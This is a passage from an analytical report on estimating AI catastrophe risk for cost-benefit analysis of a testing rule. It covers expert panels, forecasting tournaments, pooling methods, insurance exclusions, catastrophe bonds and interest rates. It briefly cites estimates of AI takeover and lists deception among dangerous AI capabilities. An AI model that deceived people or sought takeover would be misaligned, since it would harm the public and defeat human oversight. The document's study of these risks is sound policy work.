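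The experts then compare answers and discuss their reasons, but they don't have to agree. The discussion is useful mainly because it exposes misread questions and evidence that only one person knew about. Afterwards, each expert revises their estimates in private, and the organisers pool them.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Three protocols arrange these steps differently:

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Usual way of pooling |
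|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Median or mean, with equal weights |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Private estimate, group discussion, private revision | Mean, with equal weights |
| Cooke's classical model | None required | Mean, weighted by performance on test questions |

In Cooke's model, the organisers ask each expert perhaps 10 to 20 test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true answer nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges miss 8 answers out of 20, when 2 misses would be normal, gets a poor calibration score. Narrower ranges earn a higher information score. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor.

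Delphi, the classical model and IDEA all have some evidence behind them. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies comparing Delphi groups with a plain average of separate estimates. Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two, but showed no consistent advantage over other structured methods. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reanalysed 33 studies by scoring experts on some test questions and checking their pooled answers on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 studies, on a score that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration alone was slightly worse. The developers of IDEA report that estimates usually improve after the discussion.

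Regulators in other fields have used expert elicitation for decades. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on AI models as panellists, describes structured elicitation as standard in high-stakes fields and cites a 1990 study by US nuclear regulators. Before the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2006, it asked 12 experts how much a small fall in pollution would reduce deaths. For its cost-benefit analysis, it calculated the benefit separately from each answer. The results ranged from roughly $9 billion to $76 billion a year, against a cost of about $5.4 billion, so the benefits exceeded the cost whichever expert was right. Those experts could draw on long-running studies comparing death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities, but a panel on unbuilt AI systems has no similar evidence.

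### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

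That gap matters less for the example rule than it seems to. Spread evenly over the period, the experts' estimate is about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.005%. If extinction counts as a loss of $4,420 trillion, as in the break-even calculation, a $2 billion rule breaks even if it removes 0.12% of the risk on the experts' estimate, or 0.93% on the superforecasters'. On either estimate, an official would adopt the rule if they thought testing removed 5% of the extinction risk and reject it if they thought testing removed none.

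Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more:

| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
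| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

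Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Weighting the participants by their record, as in Cooke's model, would therefore not have clearly favoured the higher or the lower estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters made larger errors than the experts on AI progress, but this doesn't show that their extinction estimates were worse, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

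The institute later asked people who disagreed to work through their reasons together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined to include extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. Each group had only about 11 participants, which seems too few to represent a field. When the organisers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 32% and 1%. Much of the 170-fold gap on the original question may therefore concern what would happen to the survivors, which has little bearing on a rule whose benefit is lives saved now.

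### Panels since 2025

Newer surveys cover smaller, nearer-term harms. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The conditional estimate was still useful despite the wrong timing forecast, because an analyst could switch from 0.3% to 1.5%.

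A randomised trial tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. All 153 participants had the internet, and half also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The results were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores but, in this trial, overestimated its practical help. The probability of an accident, p, depends on both, so their record doesn't show whether their estimates of p are too high or too low.

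The institute also runs a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. In mid-2026, it asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across most work by 2030. The same experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%.

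*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, it was 21.5%. But the study defines catastrophe much more broadly, to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or grave damage to things like democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of these harms already cost more than that each year.

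The estimates are easier to compare as yearly probabilities, assuming that the risk is constant:

| Panel and event | Original estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, extinction from AI | 0.38% to 3% by 2100 | 0.005% to 0.04% |
| LEAP, AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% to 10% by 2100 | 0.03% to 0.14% |
| Biorisk panel, epidemic caused by people | 0.3% to 1.5% in 2028 | 0.3% to 1.5% |
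| LEAP, 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% in five years | 4.7% |

None of these events matches the accident in the example rule. The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage can be settled easily, but its answer is hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis because the two losses differ so much in size. At $13 million a life, 50 deaths are a loss of $650 million. With a probability of 3.9% a year, the expected annual loss is about $25 million if every such event is that small and $3.9 billion if each does $100 billion of damage. A regulator who plans to use a panel's answers in such an analysis should therefore ask about several ranges of loss separately.

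### Breaking a harm into steps

Instead of asking for the probability of a disaster directly, organisers can ask about each event that leads to it. SaferAI, a research organisation, does this for cyberattacks. Its method calculates expected yearly harm as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, such as getting into a network and then avoiding detection. The researchers first set a value for each input assuming no use of AI, based on past incidents and other data, and an outside expert reviews it. A panel of experts then estimates a range for each input for AI models that can solve progressively harder test problems. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

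In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models and asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates for one of them. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also diverged more as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so they were least useful for the systems that a rule written in advance would cover. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

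Breaking the problem into steps shows where experts disagree, but small errors multiply. An expert who overestimates each of five steps by half overestimates the result by a factor of 7.6. The model may also leave out routes to the disaster, which makes the total too low. A single model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The method is especially weak for severe harm because its ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates risk when losses have a fat tail, and would model extreme cases separately.

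### Personal estimates

The estimates that reach the public often come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. In November, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told a Toronto audience there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

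Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to about 1.05% a year. For a loss of $4,420 trillion, the expected loss would be $46 trillion a year, more than the GDP of the United States. The example rule would break even if it removed one part in 23,000 of that risk. Christiano's phrase can't be used in the formula because one listener may take "high" to mean 10% and another 60%.

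Either man may be at least as accurate as a panel, and both know far more about AI than most panellists. But nobody asked them a defined question, recorded a range or made them answer objections before they settled on a figure. Journalists are also more likely to report an alarming estimate than a dull one. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP partly in response to this kind of debate. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute contrasts precise predictions with "overconfident proclamations".

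### AI systems as forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask AI models instead. The models' forecasting has improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best model on one leaderboard in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In a separate contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

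These contests use questions that are answered within months. They show that AI can forecast elections and prices about as well as skilled people can, but they provide little evidence of how well it can forecast a disaster with no precedent. When Murray and colleagues had AI models play cybersecurity experts, the models' probabilities were close to those of human experts. But the models often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities, and their ranges were narrower. Averaging the answers from several roles played by one model also doesn't remove errors the roles share. A regulator would have another reason for caution if a developer it regulates had trained the forecasting model.

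### Pooling four estimates

Suppose that four experts have been through the whole procedure and still disagree. They put the yearly risk of the example accident at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and testing would remove a fifth of it. The organisers can pool the estimates in three common ways:

| Method | Pooled risk | Reduction from testing | Benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.8% | 0.56 points | $5.6 billion |
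| Median | 0.55% | 0.11 points | $1.1 billion |
| Geometric mean | 0.32% | 0.06 points | $0.6 billion |

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by four. The median of four numbers is halfway between the middle two. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of all four, which is like averaging their number of zeros. The rule costs $2 billion, so it passes only when the arithmetic mean is used, even though the experts' answers are the same in every row.

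The argument for using the arithmetic mean is that if each of the four experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of the accident is the average of their estimates. The rule would lose almost $2 billion a year under the most optimistic estimate, lose $1.8 billion under the second, break even under the third and gain $18 billion under the fourth, for an average gain of about $3.6 billion a year.

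One expert's 10% estimate accounts for nine tenths of that average, and the rule would fail if that expert had said anything below 2.9%. Weighting the experts by performance doesn't remove this dependence on one person. The rule would pass unless that expert's weight fell below 6.5%, assuming the other three shared the remaining weight equally.

The median avoids this problem but is too insensitive to extreme estimates. It would stay at 0.55% even if the fourth expert raised their estimate from 10% to 100%. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low estimates. If the first expert lowered theirs to one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall to about 0.02%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

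The right way to average experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If they have different theories of how AI will behave, and one of those theories is roughly correct, the arithmetic mean is appropriate because the high estimate may be the right one. If they share a theory and their errors are as likely to multiply the true figure by ten as to divide it by ten, the arithmetic mean is too high, and the median or geometric mean is closer. Disagreement about AI looks more like the first case, since people such as those in the adversarial collaboration keep their positions even after long discussion. For severe harm, this favours the arithmetic mean if the organisers have good reason to take the highest estimate seriously.

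In the tournament, the median was more accurate than individual forecasters, but that doesn't show it is better than the mean. An official who multiplies the probability p by a trillion dollars needs the mean of the distribution, not the median. Published surveys also differ partly because LEAP reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried experts can pull up.

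An analyst can also keep the estimates separate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study of scientific research and one of the few to address this problem directly, runs its calculations once with superforecasters' estimates and once with experts'. Readers can then see whether the disagreement affects the conclusion. In the four-expert example it does, so someone must still choose which estimates to use.

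### Biases in the answers

Whoever selects the panel has a large influence on the result. If a panel had nine members who shared the sceptics' 0.12% and one who shared the concerned group's 20%, its mean would be 2.1%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 10%. People who work on AI risk have often chosen the field because they think the danger is serious. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, some participants nominated themselves, and all participants rated only the risks they knew best. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers report that it had no influence on the data or analysis. Employees of AI companies may lean towards lower estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that if regulators set a maximum acceptable risk, companies will have an incentive to produce artificially low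 estimates.

People also anchor on the first number they see. Delphi and IDEA both show experts the group's answers, which can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Before forecasters saw the laboratory trial's results and one another's estimates, the middle half of their estimates of the risk of an outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Afterward, their estimates moved closer together. They may have learned from the trial or simply copied one another. Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer by secretly altering 3 of 12 probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of data.

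Forms that accept only whole percentages distort small probabilities. An expert who believes the risk is 0.01% must write 0% or 1%. If the two most optimistic of the four experts both round up to 1%, the geometric mean rises from 0.32% to 1.8%, so the rule passes on that method too and breaks even on the median. If both round down, the geometric mean is zero. Organisers can reduce this error by asking for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, and listing familiar events with similar odds.

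Careless wording can be just as misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because it had presented a question about other panellists' views as if it asked for a probability. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* discuss the correction. A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the 272-expert study, pointed out that if experts count any disaster in which AI plays some part, the estimate will include disasters that would have happened without AI, which a testing rule can't be credited with preventing.

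Estimates also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Nobody can check the most important estimates in time to learn from them, because even decades without an accident are weak evidence about a rare event. Good scores on frequent events don't solve this problem, as the tournament showed. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues concluded that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommended using them to help set limits on AI systems' capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus.

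### Estimating what a rule would do

A cost-benefit analysis also needs e, the share of the risk that testing removes, but surveys cover this much less often. The biorisk panel is an exception. When its members assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25%. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, these measures would save 850 lives a year in expectation, worth $11 billion at $13 million a life.

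The calculation shows that experts can answer such questions, but it isn't evidence that their answers are accurate. The panel judged the measures together, so the effect of either one alone can't be worked out from the figure. Subtracting the median risk with a rule from the median risk without it can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 3% without a rule, and at 0.9%, 0.2% and 2.9% with it. The median falls by 1.1 percentage points, from 2% to 0.9%, although two of the three think the rule removes only 0.1 points. Organisers should ask each expert for the reduction and pool those answers.

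Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to assume "pragmatic" measures against AI risk, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. They deliberately kept the description of these measures short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The package is therefore too vague to cost or to compare with the example rule.

Estimating e may be harder than estimating p, because e is a causal effect. The laboratory trial directly tested forecasts of a causal effect. The median forecasts implied that AI would raise the novices' success rate by 15 points, but AI didn't raise the rate at all. Experts who design safety tests may be similarly optimistic about what the tests will achieve.

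Breaking the accident into steps can help, because a rule usually acts on only one of them. Suppose that each year there is a 50% chance that a developer finishes a system capable of causing the accident, a 10% chance that such a system has a fatal flaw, a 40% chance that the developer's own checks miss it, and a 10% chance that the flaw then causes the accident. The yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If compulsory testing cuts the chance of missing the flaw from 40% to 20%, it lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. Specialists in testing would need to estimate only those two chances of missing the flaw, and other people could estimate the rest.

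The link between p and e described earlier can also distort a panel's result, because the expert most worried about the risk may also expect the least from the rule. Suppose that, of the four experts, the one who puts the risk at 10% thinks testing removes only 1% of it, while the others still say 20%. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives 0.42 points, and the rule passes easily, but multiplying each expert's risk by that expert's share and then averaging gives 0.08 points, and the rule fails.

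## Prices from related markets

Buyers and sellers in a market can lose much more money than panellists if their estimates are wrong, so some economists prefer to infer unknown quantities from prices. A proxy market is one whose prices analysts use to infer the value or probability of something that nobody trades directly. Nobody sells protection from the accident in the example rule, but analysts can use the extra pay for dangerous jobs, the premiums that insurers charge AI developers for liability cover, and the prices of bonds that mature decades from now.

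Analysts use wages and survey answers to help put a money value on the loss, L, and insurance premiums, bond yields and betting odds to help estimate the yearly probability of the accident, p. Few prices help with both. For example, a roofer's pay depends on how much people value safety, but it doesn't depend on how AI systems fail.

### Wages and the value of a life

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from wages by comparing workers' pay with death rates in their occupations. They use regression to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of education, experience and region. Suppose a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,300 a year more than a safer job that is otherwise the same. For every 10,000 workers who take the riskier job, employers pay an extra $13 million a year and one extra worker dies on average, so the value of a statistical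 life is $13 million.

The inference holds only if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. The estimate will be too high if some of the extra pay is for other drawbacks of the job, such as noise or night shifts. It will be too low for the public as a whole if the people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs. Unlike roofers, the victims of an AI accident would not have agreed to the risk in return for money.

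For the example rule, these errors matter less than the uncertainty about p. Gilson gives $10 million as the value the US government generally uses. At that value, the loss falls from $1 trillion to $850 billion, and the rule must cut yearly risk by about 0.24 percentage points to break even, up from 0.2. Any such value may not apply when tens of thousands of people die at once, a separate problem discussed earlier.

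### Asking people what they would pay

Where there is no market, researchers can simulate one with a survey. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) explains that in contingent valuation, researchers ask people directly what they would pay, or whether they would pay a stated sum. In choice modelling, respondents choose between packages that differ in price and other features, and researchers use these choices to work out the value of each feature.

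*Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) describes a contingent valuation survey about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The researchers first tested the questionnaire on students in Milan. In the survey itself, they asked people whether they would pay €30 once, and reminded them that this would leave them less to spend on other things. People who were unsure could give a middle answer instead of yes or no.

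A survey about the example rule might ask different households about different sums. Suppose 70% would pay $5 a year, 40% would pay $20 and 15% would pay $50. If researchers cautiously assume that nobody would pay more than the highest of these sums they accept, the average is:

0.30 × $5 + 0.25 × $20 + 0.15 × $50 = $14

The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the total is about $1.8 billion a year, slightly less than the rule costs.

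People often say they would pay more than they actually do. Their answers also vary little with the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In the example, lowering the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points saves lives worth about $10 per household, and lowering it by 0.02 points saves lives worth $1. Households might well offer $14 for either. The survey would then measure support for AI safety in general, which doesn't help choose between a good rule and a useless one.

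People's answers about tiny risks can be far too high to use. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which people considered a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. About half would not swallow one for $220,000. If a life is valued at $13 million, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth 1.3 cents. Someone who refuses $220,000 is choosing as if their life were worth more than $220 trillion, and an agency that used that figure would adopt almost any safety rule. Some of those who refused may not have believed the odds.

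For AI, the published figures come mainly from models rather than surveys. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a typical person would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Jones arrives at $100,000 a person for a 1% risk by multiplying that risk by an official value of life. Both results follow from assumptions about how much people value survival, so neither is evidence of what the public would pay.

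### Insurance premiums and exclusions

An insurance premium has to cover the expected payout plus the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose a developer pays $12 million a year for a policy that pays $1 billion after a serious accident. If $2 million of the premium covers costs and profit, the implied annual probability of such an accident is $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. An analyst can make this calculation only if they know the policy's terms and the policy covers the accident in question.

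Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers covered AI losses under ordinary liability policies because those policies didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Customers were paying for some AI cover, but insurers didn't price it separately. Insurers treated hacking the same way until about 20 years ago, when they began to exclude it and sell separate cyber policies.

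Insurers are now excluding AI from general liability policies. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" it. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting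 them.

An exclusion is even less useful to a regulator than a vague premium, because it contains no number. An insurer may exclude AI because it thinks accidents are likely, because it has no data, or because one fault could produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

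Shared faults also raise premiums above expected losses when insurers do offer cover. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than twice that. If all the firms use the same AI system and fail together, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion available for the one year in a hundred when everyone claims. If investors want an 8% yearly return for providing that money, the premiums must total $900 million. An analyst who divided this by the $10 billion of cover would conclude that the yearly risk was 9%, nine times the true figure.

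A lawyer told Jergler that some insurers may decide to charge for AI risk instead of excluding it. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, also wants a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions. But developers can buy only limited cover. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person put the figure much lower. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't fully cover the bill, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026). In that filing, made in October 2026 before a planned public share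 sale, Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise.

### Losses larger than the developer

Even a competitive insurance market with perfect information would underprice a severe accident. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. But the developer can't pay more than it owns, so it would never buy more than $100 billion of cover, and a fair premium for that cover is $1 billion a year. Victims would bear the other $9 billion of expected loss, which isn't included in any price.

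| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| The developer | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| An insurer with a $300 million policy limit | $300 million | $3 million |

An analyst who knows the policy limit can still calculate the probability of the accident by dividing the $3 million premium by the $300 million limit, which gives 1%. This works only if the trillion-dollar accident is the only possible one. If there is also a 4% chance of a $400 million accident, the fair premium rises to $15 million, and the analyst can't tell how much of the implied 5% comes from severe accidents. A liability premium therefore understates the expected loss from a severe accident but can overstate the probability of one.

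The limit on liability also weakens a developer's reason to be careful. If testing costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk, society gains $5 billion, but the developer's expected bill falls by only $500 million, so the developer won't test voluntarily. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil discusses the extreme case of a company that destroys the world and loses far less than the world does. He adds that developers can escape the cost of less catastrophic harms. They pay for harm to strangers only if a court makes them.

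The price falls further if people expect a government bailout. Suppose everyone believes that taxpayers would cover $60 billion of the developer's $100 billion liability to keep it in business. A fair premium for the remaining $40 billion is $400 million, although the danger hasn't changed. For extinction, the fair premium is zero at any probability, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

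### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds avoid some of these problems. Investors put money into a safe account and receive extra interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer that issued the bond keeps the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond matures. Insurers have issued such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s and for cyberattacks since 2023.

A bond for AI accidents could pay out if, for example, an accident killed at least 10,000 people. Because the trigger depends on the size of the disaster rather than the size of the payout, a $500 million bond could put a price on the risk of a trillion-dollar accident. The developer's assets don't matter, because the money for the payout is already set aside.

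It is difficult to infer p from the bond's interest because investors want much more than the expected loss in return for risking everything. If the bond pays 3 percentage points of extra interest and investors demand three times the expected loss, p is 1%. If they demand twice the expected loss, p is 1.5%, and if they demand six times, it is 0.5%. If testing removes a fifth of the risk, the example rule passes at 1.5% and fails at 0.5%. Analysts can check the multiple for hurricanes against storm records, but they would have to guess it for AI. Someone would also have to rule on whether AI had caused the disaster, and, as with insurance, a payout after extinction is worthless.

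### Long-term interest rates

Extinction could still affect prices before it happened, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) extend this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, arguing that people who expect AI to make everyone rich also have less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers must offer more interest, so if investors expected either outcome soon, long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates should be high.

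In its simplest form, the relationship is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about 1 percentage point to the rate.

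The inference holds only if investors have thought about AI and judged it well, and if extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer. Changes in expectations about AI must also be large enough to distinguish from other influences on interest rates. Chow and colleagues find some support for the link with growth. In data from inflation-linked bonds, a country whose expected growth is 1 percentage point higher has a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a broader sample based on inflation forecasts, the difference is about 0.2 points, and expected growth explains only 1% of the variation in rates. The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes mostly from individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

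In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He takes this as evidence that investors don't expect 30% growth soon, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

Extinction risk is at least as hard to detect. The simple formula gives 2% in ordinary times. If extinction risk explained the whole gap between that and 2.75%, the risk would be 0.75% a year, or about 20% over 30 years. But the gap may have nothing to do with extinction. Technology firms are borrowing heavily, and Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, notes that data-centre investment is pushing rates up while weaker housing investment offsets it. A rate in the normal range is therefore compatible with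 either no extinction risk or a large one. The example accident would have too small an effect for the method to detect. Even if p is 1%, the accident adds about 1.5 in a million to the average American's yearly risk of death, which would raise the interest rate by 0.00015 percentage points.

Other economists doubt that rates would rise even if AI did transform the economy. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people would still have a reason to save if AI kept producing new goods they wanted, because extra money would stay valuable. Greater uncertainty about the future also makes people save more. A later post, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), quotes a paper in which Caleb Maresca models an economy where people differ in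 wealth and AI automates most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a race to build up wealth before AI arrives raises rates instead.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines yields on long-term US government bonds around the dates of 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds similar falls for models that developers keep to themselves, but rises for models that anyone can download.

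In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome can be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If an official treated the whole change as a fall in extinction risk and valued the loss from extinction at $4,420 trillion, the average release would have prevented $4.3 trillion of expected loss a year, and any rule that delayed releases would look disastrous. Andrews and Farboodi don't draw that conclusion, but list other explanations. AI may enrich people who save a lot, or may make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, an idea that *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explores.

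Extinction risk is hard to isolate from market prices. If two assets pay out on the same date, extinction before then makes both worthless, so the ratio of their prices is the same whether the risk is zero or 50%. The risk could change only the overall level of prices, which many other things also affect. Investors who think the market underestimates the danger can't easily correct prices, because they profit only if other people come to agree with them before extinction occurs.

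### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Good AI outcomes may raise them and extinction would make shares worthless, so a steady price could mean that investors expect neither outcome or that the two expectations offset each other. Chow and colleagues add that governments might seize a successful developer's profits, that the winning company might not be publicly listed, and that higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future profits.

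A high price for AI shares may not be a sign of optimism. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper by a Federal Reserve economist that was mostly generated by AI agents, presents a model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking away their other income. The more they fear that outcome, the more they pay. Company spending is also limited as evidence. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026) points out that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. That shows they expect large profits, but not that they expect their products to be safe.

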